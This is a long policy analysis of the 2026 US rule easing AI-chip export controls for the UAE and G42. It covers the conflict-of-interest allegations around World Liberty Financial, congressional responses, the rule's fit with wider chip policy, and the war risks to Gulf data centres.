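Two weeks after the Dubai announcement, the United States and the UAE reached their preliminary agreement on chip imports. The Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips for G42 that November. In July 2026 BIS exempted G42 from licensing and promised MGX a favourable review of its applications.

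### Warren's charge and the replies to it

Warren responded the day BIS released the rule. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler to testify. She also said that Trump had made a $263 million "windfall related to this deal", part of about $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency income on his financial disclosure for 2025. Her statement doesn't break down the $263 million, which is higher than the reported $187 million, perhaps because it includes later instalments.

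The Senate Democrats' report, which came out before the rule, is more cautious than Warren's statement. It lists ten developments after the stake sale that helped the UAE, including the chip approvals, an arms sale and a pardon for Binance's founder, and says they "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. The list is one-sided. One item, G42's announcement of its own assurance framework, was not a government decision, and another, the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, helped many countries. The list also leaves out the UAE's disappointments, such as the long wait for an approval much smaller than G42 had sought.

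The White House and World Liberty gave their main replies in February, when the controversy was about the 2025 chip decisions. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and there were "no conflicts of interest". World Liberty spokesman David Wachsman called any link between the sale and the administration's chip policy "100% false", and said neither Trump nor Witkoff had played any part in the sale (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026)). Trump told reporters, "I don't know about it," and said his sons were handling the business, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026).

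If Trump did not know who had bought the stake, the sale could not have influenced his chip decisions in 2025. That defence does not apply to the July rule, because the sale had been public for more than five months by then.

In July the Commerce Department defended the rule on general grounds, citing the defence partnership and the UAE's help against Iran. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report, points out that nothing in the rule shows that the UAE's dealings with World Liberty influenced the department.

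MGX's explanation for choosing USD1, the president's family's token, is not very convincing. It told Forbes that Binance had asked for payment in cryptocurrency and that MGX picked USD1 for reasons including its conservative reserves and "compliance history", but the token was new and had almost no history. World Liberty's lawyers had given senators a different account in May 2025, saying that without USD1 the parties would have settled in a foreign currency, most likely UAE dirhams (Warren and Merkley (2025)). If Binance wanted cryptocurrency, the natural alternative was an established dollar token such as Tether's. The mismatch between the two accounts does not prove that MGX was seeking favour.

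### A conflict of interest is not proof of a bargain

An official has a conflict of interest when a private interest could affect a public decision, whether or not it does. Trump had one by any ordinary definition, because his family gained from Tahnoon's money while his administration decided what Tahnoon's companies could buy. Forbes reports that Trump is the sole beneficiary of the trust that holds his businesses and that his eldest son is its trustee. Bruggeman and Brennan (2026) note in *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment* that a blind trust would normally have an independent trustee.

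That does not make the arrangement illegal. Trump has noted that conflict-of-interest laws do not apply to him, according to a New York Times article on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times* page. The Constitution bars a president from accepting payments or gifts from a foreign state without Congress's consent. But the parties signed the World Liberty sale before Trump took office, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the lawsuits from his first term over his businesses without deciding how far the ban reaches.

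Ethics rules apply to Witkoff, and accounts of his conduct differ. Business Standard (2025), summarising the Times, reports that he argued for giving chips to the UAE while his family's company was doing business with the Emiratis. A person close to him told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he was briefed on the G42 negotiations but took no part in them.

Proving a corrupt bargain would take evidence that someone offered or gave the money in return for the chips. The Times interviewed more than 75 people for its September 2025 investigation but presented no direct evidence of this, according to Common Dreams. The reporters wrote in their article, copied in World Trade Scanner's *Abu Dhabi Gets Nvidia Chips while Trump Co Lands $2bn Crypto Investment*, that nothing showed an explicit trade of chips for crypto money. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the arrangement,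 told ABC News that Trump might have reached the same decision without the money, but "we've got no way to know that".

The order of events only weakly supports the idea of a bargain. The November 2025 approval looks like part of a wider Gulf policy, because Saudi Arabia's Humain received permission for the same number of chips on the same day. The July rule favoured the UAE alone, but it came eighteen months after the World Liberty sale and less than five months after the start of a war in which the UAE came under heavy fire. The war is a plausible reason for rewarding the Emirati government, but it explains the promise to MGX less well. MGX invests in data centres and may have ordinary reasons to import servers, but BIS did not say why it specifically mentioned the company.

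Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reports that the administration ignored warnings from career staff at the Commerce Department. The report relies on three former officials and two other people. If it is right, political leaders overrode their staff's advice, but they may have done so for diplomatic reasons rather than bad ones.

### Letters, a hearing and the new majorities

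Democrats were in the minority in both houses throughout this period, so they could seldom compel answers to their questions. In May 2025 Warren, Chuck Schumer and other senators called the first Gulf chip deals part of a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls (Export Compliance Daily, *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE, Saudis*, 2025). After MGX's use of USD1 became public, Senator Richard Blumenthal and twelve colleagues filed a resolution to enforce the constitutional ban on foreign payments, but Senate Republicans blocked it. On 23 June 2026 the senior Democrats on five Senate panels asked the Republican chairs for hearings on the World Liberty sale. In their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they asked that officials explain under oath what they knew about the payments and when they knew it.

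Kessler appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, at a hearing arranged before the rule came out. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked whether he or Lutnick had discussed the UAE controls with World Liberty or the president's family. Kessler said he had not, but did not answer for Lutnick, according to a letter her office released on 19 August. When another Democrat, Bill Keating, asked whether he had discussed the controls with Witkoff, Kessler declined to say. The letter asked Lutnick directly whether he had discussed them with World Liberty or the family, and whether the White House had requested the change. It set a deadline of 2 September for a reply, but none appears to be public.

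Warren had sent Lutnick seven questions of her own on 5 August. In her letter, also published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she asks for any analysis of the risk that Chinese military or intelligence agencies could use G42's chips. She overstates the rule in one place, saying that G42 gets licence-free access to "other sensitive U.S. technology" as well as chips.

Warren also has a stronger power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires BIS to give information obtained under the export regulations to the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee who asks for it. She used this power on 23 July in a dispute about chips reaching Huawei, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). It should also let her obtain G42's licence files, including the unpublished security conditions on its first chips. It is less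 likely to cover conversations between the White House and the president's family.

Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Two days after the election, Blumenthal, who will chair the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, wrote to World Liberty and Binance. He gave them until 4 January to hand over records voluntarily and threatened "alternative measures" if they refused (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Sends Warning to Targets of Investigations into Crypto Corruption, Immigration Abuses* (2026)). Once Democrats hold the majority, those measures can include subpoenas.

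World Liberty's records could show who negotiated the stake, what Tahnoon's representatives asked for and whether they discussed chips, but getting the records may take time. The company could argue that a 2020 Supreme Court decision limiting congressional demands for a president's personal papers protects some of them. MGX and G42 keep most of their records abroad, where a subpoena is hard to enforce, and the White House can claim executive privilege over its own.

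### Bills before Congress

Several bills would affect chip sales to the UAE without directly repealing the July rule. The GAIN AI Act would require chip companies to offer their products to American buyers before exporting them to countries of concern, which Warren's office says include the UAE. The Senate passed a version in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law. The Chip Security Act, which Warren introduced with the Republican Tom Cotton, would direct the Commerce Secretary to require security mechanisms for advanced chips. Depending on their design, these could help BIS detect whether G42's chips had left Abu Dhabi, but they probably wouldn't show who was renting them.

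In a letter to the Senate's leaders on 13 July, Warren also demanded that any law on cryptocurrency stop presidents, senior officials, members of Congress and their families from profiting from the industry (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Such a ban could prevent this kind of conflict in future, but it would not change the UAE's export status.

The chip bills have some Republican support. The White House and the chip industry have strongly opposed them, according to The Edge Singapore.

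### How the rule could be reversed

A later administration could undo the July rule as quickly as this one made it, by issuing a new rule that returns the UAE to group D:4. Most federal agencies must publish a proposal and consider public comments before adopting or repealing a rule, but the 2018 Act exempts BIS from these steps. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* that the July rule took effect on a Friday, four days before its formal publication. The Act also rules out most lawsuits over whether BIS had good reasons, so G42 would struggle to block a reversal in court.

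BIS would have to amend the regulations, however. An announcement of non-enforcement, like the one that ended the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, can only loosen controls, because BIS can't enforce a licence requirement that is no longer in the text. Acting hastily also risks mistakes. Warren argues that the 2025 announcement accidentally weakened a separate rule on chip factories, which depended on the licence requirement that BIS had stopped enforcing.

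Congress could try to act before the next presidential term begins in January 2029. It could order BIS to require licences again, or make the UAE's status depend on specific safeguards. Trump could veto the bill, and an override takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. The Congressional Review Act lets the Senate reject a recent rule by simple majority, without a filibuster, but Trump could veto that too. Whether the new Congress could still use it against a rule from July depends on how many days the old one sat. Attaching the change to a defence or spending bill that Trump wants to sign may be more realistic, though negotiators can easily drop such a provision, as they did with the GAIN AI Act.

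Congress does not need Trump's signature to pressure BIS before G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027. By then the new committee chairs will have had three months to call Lutnick and Kessler to testify.

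## Whether the relaxation fits wider US chip policy

BIS made four major decisions about AI chips in 2026, and the July rule was the third. In January it opened a route for American companies to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. In May it told exporters that they still needed licences to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In July it exempted the Emirati buyers, and in November it imposed licence requirements on five countries that had faced few restrictions. The two relaxations helped China, a rival, and the UAE, which BIS had treated as a risk for years, while the November requirements fell on several friendly countries, including Thailand, a treaty ally.

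### H200 sales to China

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to "approved customers" in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. BIS published the rule on 15 January. It had previously presumed it would refuse such applications, but now judges them case by case, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000, which admits the H200 and excludes Blackwells. The supplier must also send China no more than half of what it ships to US buyers, have an independent American laboratory check every shipment, and show that American customers will still have enough chips.

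The law forbids BIS to charge fees for licence applications, so the government needed another way to collect its 25 per cent. Alongside the new export policy, the administration announced a 25 per cent tariff on the H200 and similar chips. The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so Nvidia has to import chips made abroad, and pay the tariff, before it can send them to China. The law firm ArentFox Schiff thinks the tariff may be how the government takes its share without breaking the law.

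The scale of the approvals became public on 19 November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licence records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) says suppliers asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000. Tencent and its subsidiaries accounted for 150,000 of these and Alibaba for 75,000, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have about eleven times the computing power of the 35,000 Blackwells that G42 had permission to buy.

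But the records, which run from December 2025 to May 2026, are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Beijing was partly responsible for the delay. Domino Theory explains that Chinese officials were slow to allow imports because they wanted to protect Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. In the week of the July rule, they were reportedly letting some large companies buy a limited number of H200s to train models, but not to run them.

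Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the four buyers the committee highlighted, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. The list does not itself ban exports. Domino Theory says Alibaba was added in June, after the last approvals in the records, though Tencent had been on the list since January 2025.

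### The May guidance

The guidance of 31 May dealt with a gap that BIS had created. The regulations' headquarters test, which depended on where a buyer's parent company was based, applied only to weaker chips because the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement already covered the strongest ones. Once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, an exporter could argue that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia was free to buy Blackwells. Covington explains that BIS ruled out this argument by reading the headquarters test as covering the strongest chips too.

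Oddly, the guidance and the January rule together give a Chinese company a better chance of importing H200s to Shanghai than to its own subsidiary in Dubai. ArentFox Schiff notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse H200s to companies with Chinese parents, which must mean those outside China, since otherwise the January rule would cancel itself. One practical reason for the difference is that chips sent from the United States to China have to pass through American customs and the testing laboratory, while chips sent from Taiwan to Dubai do not.

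### Licences for five more countries

In the November rule, BIS required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It said these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and gave the Commerce Secretary power to add others. Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Before the rule, suppliers could generally ship to non-Chinese companies in all five countries without a licence. Singapore said it was reviewing the controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

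BIS released the rule during a scandal over Megaspeed, a company that bought Nvidia chips and may have passed some of them to China. Johnson reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days before the rule came out (he returned on 23 November). Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that House Democrats were meanwhile seeking records on a diversion investigation in Singapore.

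The Megaspeed affair probably affected the timing and may help explain why Singapore is on the list, but it is less likely to have produced the whole policy. Officials could hardly have written the 132-page rule in a few days, and Morrison Foerster says people in the field had generally expected some of the changes. The affair also doesn't explain the choice of Brazil. BIS's summary of the rule gives no separate evidence for any of the five.

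### The UAE beside its neighbours and the five

| Country | Standing with Washington | Diversion concern | Who needs a licence for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Major Defense Partner; $1.4 trillion pledged | Rerouting of goods to Iran; disputed claims about G42 and Huawei | Everyone except listed buyers |
| Saudi Arabia | Major Non-NATO Ally; nearly $1 trillion pledged | Commercial ties to China | Everyone |
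| Israel | Fought the 2026 Iran campaign with the United States | Past disputes over arms sales to China | Mainly companies with Chinese parents |
| The five November countries | Thailand and Brazil are Major Non-NATO Allies | BIS's finding of higher-than-normal risk | Everyone except American-headquartered companies |

Israel is in group D:4, but BIS exempts it from that group's chip licence requirement because it is also in A:6, a second tier of favoured countries. An ordinary Israeli company can therefore buy Blackwells without a licence, while an unlisted Emirati company cannot. Israel is at a disadvantage for other sensitive goods, because A:6 countries can use the STA exception for fewer items. Accounts of the July rule, such as Semafor's, tend to present Israel as having been left behind, which is right about the full package but misleading about chips.

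Saudi Arabia is the better comparison. It is in D:4 and has no such exemption, so suppliers need a licence for every buyer there, including American ones. Humain got its Blackwell approval on the same day as G42. According to Just Security, Humain had at least some of the chips by December 2025, about five months before the UAE announced that G42's first batch had arrived. Licensing alone therefore can't explain G42's long wait.

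Humain has continued to expand under licensing. By the end of August 2026 it was serving customers with AMD's MI355X chips, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October it announced another 84 megawatts of computing with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). Those 84 megawatts could support roughly 30,000 to 40,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 over three years that Humain had advertised. Supporters of the July rule could reasonably say that licensing allows growth, but more slowly than the Gulf wants.

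Humain is also less careful than G42 about Chinese partners. In September it presented an Arabic language model it had commissioned from the Chinese company MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). G42 had publicly broken with China. If BIS was choosing between the two companies on that basis, it had some reason to prefer G42.

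The UAE's diversion record is harder to compare with Singapore's or Malaysia's. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that went on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. No public case shows AI chips going from G42 to China, but exports to G42 needed a licence from late 2023. For most of that time, suppliers could ship to Singapore and Malaysia without one, so smugglers had good reason to work there instead. G42's record under licensing is therefore limited evidence of what will happen without licensing.

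American companies face different rules in Malaysia and the UAE. In Malaysia, any company headquartered in the United States can receive chips without a licence if the exporter files reports. In the UAE, only the eight American companies on the list are exempt, but BIS published no similar reporting duty for their shipments. A small American cloud company would therefore find it easier to get chips in Malaysia, while Microsoft's suppliers have less paperwork in the UAE.

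### Does one principle explain the decisions?

Officials and commentators have given four main reasons for the decisions. None of them accounts for all four.

| Possible aim | H200 sales to China | May guidance | July rule | Five-country licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain China | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spread American technology | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Reward partners | No | No | Yes | No |
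| Raise revenue | Yes | No | Partly | No |

#### Containing China

Selling China hundreds of thousands of H200s makes little sense as containment unless the aim is to keep Chinese companies a generation behind and limit how much they can buy. The January rule fits that more modest aim because it keeps Blackwells out and caps the volume. The May guidance stops Chinese companies from buying the stronger chips through foreign subsidiaries, and the November licences make smuggling through Southeast Asia harder.

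US policy can also be read as allowing Chinese companies to use American computing power only with Washington's permission. Tencent could get approval to import 150,000 H200s, while a data centre in Abu Dhabi now needs a licence to rent Tencent 758 of them under the remote-access part of the November rule. BIS decides in both cases, however absurd the difference in numbers looks. The July rule doesn't fit this reading, because BIS gave up its say over G42's Chinese customers for four months.

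#### Spreading American technology

This aim explains the two relaxations well. When BIS announced the H200 policy, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The UAE's supporters say much the same about sales to Abu Dhabi. The November licences seem to work against this aim, since they make Nvidia's chips harder to buy in Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese suppliers would like to sell their own. BIS still said in November that it was committed to both protecting American technology and promoting its global adoption.

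The two goals are easier to reconcile if the administration mainly wants American companies to own the data centres. A Brazilian bank can still rent computing power from Amazon or Microsoft, whose suppliers don't need licences. The July list also fits this account quite well, since eight of the ten companies on it are American and the April 2027 deadline encourages the other two to become American. A preference for American ownership explains more of the July and November rules than any of the four stated aims, but it can't explain the exemption for the Emirati government or the H200 sales to China.

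#### Rewarding partners

Of the four aims, this is the only one that clearly explains why the UAE's ministries and armed forces got such wide access. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the whole rule in these terms. But BIS did not apply the aim consistently, so the argument works best as an account of one wartime decision. BIS tightened controls on Thailand and Brazil, though both are major non-NATO allies, and it did not promote Israel, which fought beside the United States.

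#### Raising revenue

The US government takes a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales to China, but it announced no comparable charge on G42's Blackwells. Chips that go straight from Taiwan to the Gulf do not pass through American customs, so the tariff does not apply to them. The UAE offered investment instead, and the company revenue that Freifeld mentions would benefit the Treasury only indirectly.

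The decisions also came from different people. Trump announced the China sales after what Domino Theory calls months of "aggressive lobbying" by Jensen Huang. BIS issued the May guidance to fix a drafting problem. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Officials with different priorities could easily have produced this sequence without an agreed plan. But Morrison Foerster sees a long-term trend towards tighter controls on China since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts", which would make the July rule one of the exceptions.

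### Trusting a buyer or trusting a country

Critics of the July rule say it is inconsistent for BIS to worry about Chinese access to chips through third countries while lifting controls on the UAE, which American officials had long suspected of providing that access. Leber and his co-authors made this case in Just Security before the November rule, which made the contrast greater. Singtel, a Singaporean telecoms company that builds AI data centres, now faces a licence requirement that G42 does not, and BIS has not explained why G42 would be the safer customer.

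Defenders of the rule can reply that BIS chose to trust particular buyers rather than the UAE as a whole. The rule's text supports this well: in Dubai, as in Jakarta, BIS starts from a licence requirement and exempts buyers it considers reliable. A company with well-guarded buildings and known customers can be a low-risk buyer even in a country where smuggling is common, and it makes sense for export controls to take that into account.

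The reply works well for Microsoft and the other American companies, which BIS also exempts in Southeast Asia. It is weaker for the Emirati government. BIS approved all its agencies without publicly assessing each one, which amounts to trusting the country.

G42 and Core42 are the hardest cases. The reasons in the Federal Register are mostly about the UAE as a country. If BIS trusted the two companies because of their own conduct, it would probably have explained what they had done to earn that trust. BIS may have examined them closely in private, but it published no criteria that Singtel or Humain could try to meet. The new application process could eventually produce such criteria, though it covers only buyers in the UAE.

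### The precedent for Saudi Arabia, Israel and Qatar

*Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the UAE is the first Arab country in group A:5. Just Security expects the UAE's neighbours to ask for the same status, and doubts that the US can keep favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel. It is not publicly known whether Saudi Arabia, Israel or Qatar has formally requested it since July. BIS would have to publish a rule to grant such a request, and its summary of the November rule mentions no such change. The AI cooperation that Israel and Qatar agreed with Washington that month is separate from export status.

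Saudi Arabia and Qatar, both in Country Group D:4, would gain much more than Israel. Israel already has easy access to chips, so it would benefit mostly in military and other dual-use goods. The Saudi company Humain could stop waiting for licences if BIS put it on a list like the Emirati one.

India's case gives some idea of how far the precedent might reach. The United States named India a Major Defense Partner in 2016 and moved it into Country Group A:5 in 2018. It gave the UAE the same title in 2024 and moved it into A:5 two years later, which makes the July rule look less improvised. But India had joined three of the four multilateral export control regimes by 2018, while the UAE belongs to none of them.

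BIS weakened one of its best arguments for refusing other countries when it waived that step for the UAE. Saudi Arabia also has defence ties to Washington, a huge investment pledge and an AI company, Humain, that wants American chips. BIS could object that Saudi Arabia is not a Major Defense Partner, or that Humain works with the Chinese company MiniMax. The president could remove the first objection by conferring the title himself. The second would be harder for Saudi Arabia to overcome, but BIS did not publicly ask the UAE for new limits on its own ties to China.

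## Whether the Gulf is a sound place for American-built computing

The July rule makes it easier to send American chips to a country that Iran has repeatedly attacked. Just Security argues that the rule will encourage companies to build critical infrastructure "within easy range of drone and missile strikes". It also questions whether the UAE can make full use of the chips it may now buy. Amazon's experience since March 2026 bears out the concern about strikes.

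### The attacks on Amazon

In early March, days after the war began, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. According to Fortune (2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water used to fight fires caused further damage. AWS advised customers in the UAE to move their work to other regions and suspended some billing. Tom's Hardware reported that AWS expected repairs to take several months. More strikes followed, and in April AWS's entire Bahrain region went offline. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again.

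AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that a fire or power cut in one should not stop the others. This protects less well against an enemy who can attack several zones. On 15 September AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, because the damage across several zones was more than its backup design could withstand. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS had also lost data in one of its three UAE zones and was still working on the other two. Most customers had already moved, many of them using backups. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the outage there will probably last at least ten months. Markovic described the fighting in mid-September as still escalating and expected more attacks on AWS.

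These were general cloud data centres, but Iran has threatened AI companies too. According to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, Iran published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, and called them legitimate military infrastructure. CSIS says AWS systems hosting Gulf banks and public services were also processing targeting data for the US military. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had facilities on Iran's list, and all four can now import AI chips into the UAE without a licence.

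### The Abu Dhabi campus

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the planned 5-gigawatt campus, as a possible target and included a map of the supposed site. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. Iran is not known to have hit the campus.

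The UAE is rethinking the design. Four of Reuters' sources said the full project would probably become a network of data centres around the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains, and sources also mentioned missile interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to being final, or how it would affect costs and timing. G42 said work was going ahead as planned, but that the details were under "continuous review".

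Construction has continued through the war. On 8 December Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported that the first phase was complete, with two buildings for 200 megawatts. Reuters had said to expect that much this year, but the UAE's embassy had forecast 500 megawatts. Other Emirati projects are still being announced. On 5 December Al Bayan's *«سينتكس» تخطط لمجمع ذكاء اصطناعي بسعة 200 ميجاواط في العين* (2026) described a company's plan for a 200-megawatt AI campus at Al Ain's airport.

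Estimates of how many chips these sites can hold depend on how much power each chip needs, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Just Security says that 35,000 Blackwells fill a 100-megawatt data centre, or about 2.9 kilowatts each. Soliman's estimate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt implies 2 kilowatts each. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives figures for OpenAI's Texas site that imply slightly more than 2 kilowatts.

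| Site | Chips at Just Security's rate | Chips at Soliman's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two finished buildings, 200 megawatts | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt | 350,000 | 500,000 |
| Full project, 5 gigawatts | 1.75 million | 2.5 million |

Nobody has published how many chips are there. Bhakta (2026) reports in *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* that Georgia Adamson, by then at the Institute for Progress, said on 6 May that none of the chips promised to G42 had arrived. The UAE announced the "first batch" at about the same time. Even if all 35,000 chips approved in November 2025 have since been delivered, they would fill at most half of the two finished buildings.

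### What the war does to the economics

The doubts about cost in the Just Security article come from a financial model built for the Carnegie Endowment by Teddy Tawil and by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the article with others. The model estimates what the same hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre, filled with Blackwell chips, would be worth in ten countries. It adds up twelve years of income after costs and taxes, plus the value of the business at the end. It discounts future income by about 6 per cent a year, which is one reason delays are expensive.

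In the model, each chip earns $10 an hour at first and less as newer chips appear. The owner keeps chips busy 70 per cent of the time and replaces them every four years. The model averages two cases, one in which the data centre waits for a grid connection and one in which it starts on its own gas generators. Revenue is the same in every country, so differences between countries come from construction time, costs and taxes.

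One study estimates that before the war, a large data centre in the UAE took about 22 months from announcement or the start of construction to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States. It based these figures on comparable projects, adjusted for what was known about each country's power grid. The study rates confidence in its figures for countries other than the United States as only moderate to low. It then tested two versions of the war.

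| | No war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra construction time | None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with a US data centre | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

The UAE therefore loses about 5 percentage points in the short war, or roughly $520 million on a data centre worth about $10 billion. The paper does not divide this loss among the three assumptions, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. A year's delay costs a US data centre about $550 million, so six months might cost $275 million. If Stargate UAE's reported price of $30 billion a gigawatt is typical, 100 megawatts costs $3 billion. About a fifth of that goes on things other than computing equipment, so a 10 per cent increase in their cost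 adds $60 million. Insurance at 0.5 per cent costs $15 million a year, or $180 million over twelve years. This estimate ignores discounting, tax and replacement chips, but it suggests that delay causes about half the loss and insurance about a third.

The result therefore depends heavily on the six-month delay, and the Abu Dhabi campus did not obviously suffer one. Work on it began in mid-May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first two buildings, with twice the capacity of the data centre in the model, were ready less than 19 months later. That is faster than the pre-war average of 22 months, although the finished buildings may still lack chips. The campus is also the government's favourite project, and the war began more than nine months into construction. A private company starting now could find construction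 much harder.

The paper's assumption about insurance may be too favourable to the UAE. The paper cites an estimate that war cover in the Gulf rose to $5 million for every $100 million insured after the fighting began. If that was a yearly price, it is ten times the rate in the short-war case. Insuring the whole $3 billion would then cost $150 million a year, which would do more damage than everything in the long-war case combined. Prices may have fallen since, and an owner might insure only part of the equipment, but Just Security is right to call the assumption conservative.

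Even if the short-war result is correct, it shows only that a data centre would be slightly less valuable in the UAE than in the United States. Such a centre could still be very profitable. American companies may also accept a second-best site if they can't get enough power at home, and state-backed G42 may accept lower returns than they would. The 1.7 per cent gap is also small given how uncertain the inputs are.

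### Energy, permits and protection

The UAE's speed in connecting data centres to power is a more valuable advantage than its cheap energy, though supporters of building in the Gulf usually cite energy first. Officials can order state-owned utilities to connect a data centre quickly, while an American developer has to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners. Electricity is a small part of a data centre's total cost because chips are so expensive. In the model, doubling American electricity prices costs a data centre $441 million, less than a one-year delay would cost it.

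Speed will be harder to maintain as the project grows. At full size it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The government can give one campus priority over other users, but supplying 5 gigawatts will require a lot of new generation. Some power plants and gas facilities will be exposed to attack too.

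Protecting the buildings looks affordable if it does not delay construction. Most of the money goes on computing equipment, so even a 20 per cent increase in other construction costs adds only about 4 per cent to the total. But digging into a mountain could take much longer than building in the desert, and on the model's figures a year's delay would cost several times as much as the extra construction. Interceptors and jammers would also need money and trained crews, and the strikes on Amazon's data centres showed that such defences would not stop everything.

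Spreading the data centres out would reduce the damage from any one attack. It would also give the American export control officer in the UAE more sites to visit, and leave more places where chips could go missing.

About three months into the war, The Next Web reported that some investment decisions had stopped or slowed, and that Pure Data Center Group had temporarily paused its own in the Middle East. An article from the Middle East Institute argues that the basic case for AI in the Gulf, starting with the region's investment capital, has survived, although the war has strained government finances. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reported that state-backed companies were still pressing ahead in September. That is good evidence of the governments' commitment, but weaker evidence of whether private companies would take the same risk with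 their own money.

### Staff and customers

Just Security also expects the UAE to struggle to find enough skilled people. It cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the country's AI talent was educated there, compared with more than 50 per cent in Saudi Arabia and over 90 per cent in Israel. Foreign specialists can leave when the country comes under missile attack. A shortage of skilled people would be a serious problem for G42 if it wants to train leading models of its own. It would matter less for data centres that OpenAI and Oracle operate, since much of the specialist work can be done elsewhere, though they would still need workers in Abu Dhabi to build and repair them.

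The evidence of weak demand is thinner. Just Security points out that most new Gulf deals involve applying existing AI rather than training new models, as in G42's work on banking tools with the Spanish bank Santander. But running a model for millions of users also takes many chips. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to leading models. As G42's partner, he has a reason to say so, and having the capacity to serve customers does not show that they will pay for it.

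Abu Dhabi is also well placed to serve the rest of the Middle East, Africa and parts of Europe. For most current uses of AI, though, the time data takes to travel is not important, so customers in those places can use data centres further away. Some need local computing by law, but Amazon's losses may have persuaded others to look elsewhere. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* reports that investors and analysts expect Europe to benefit as businesses spread their data over more locations. Semafor also says that G42 has built four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE.

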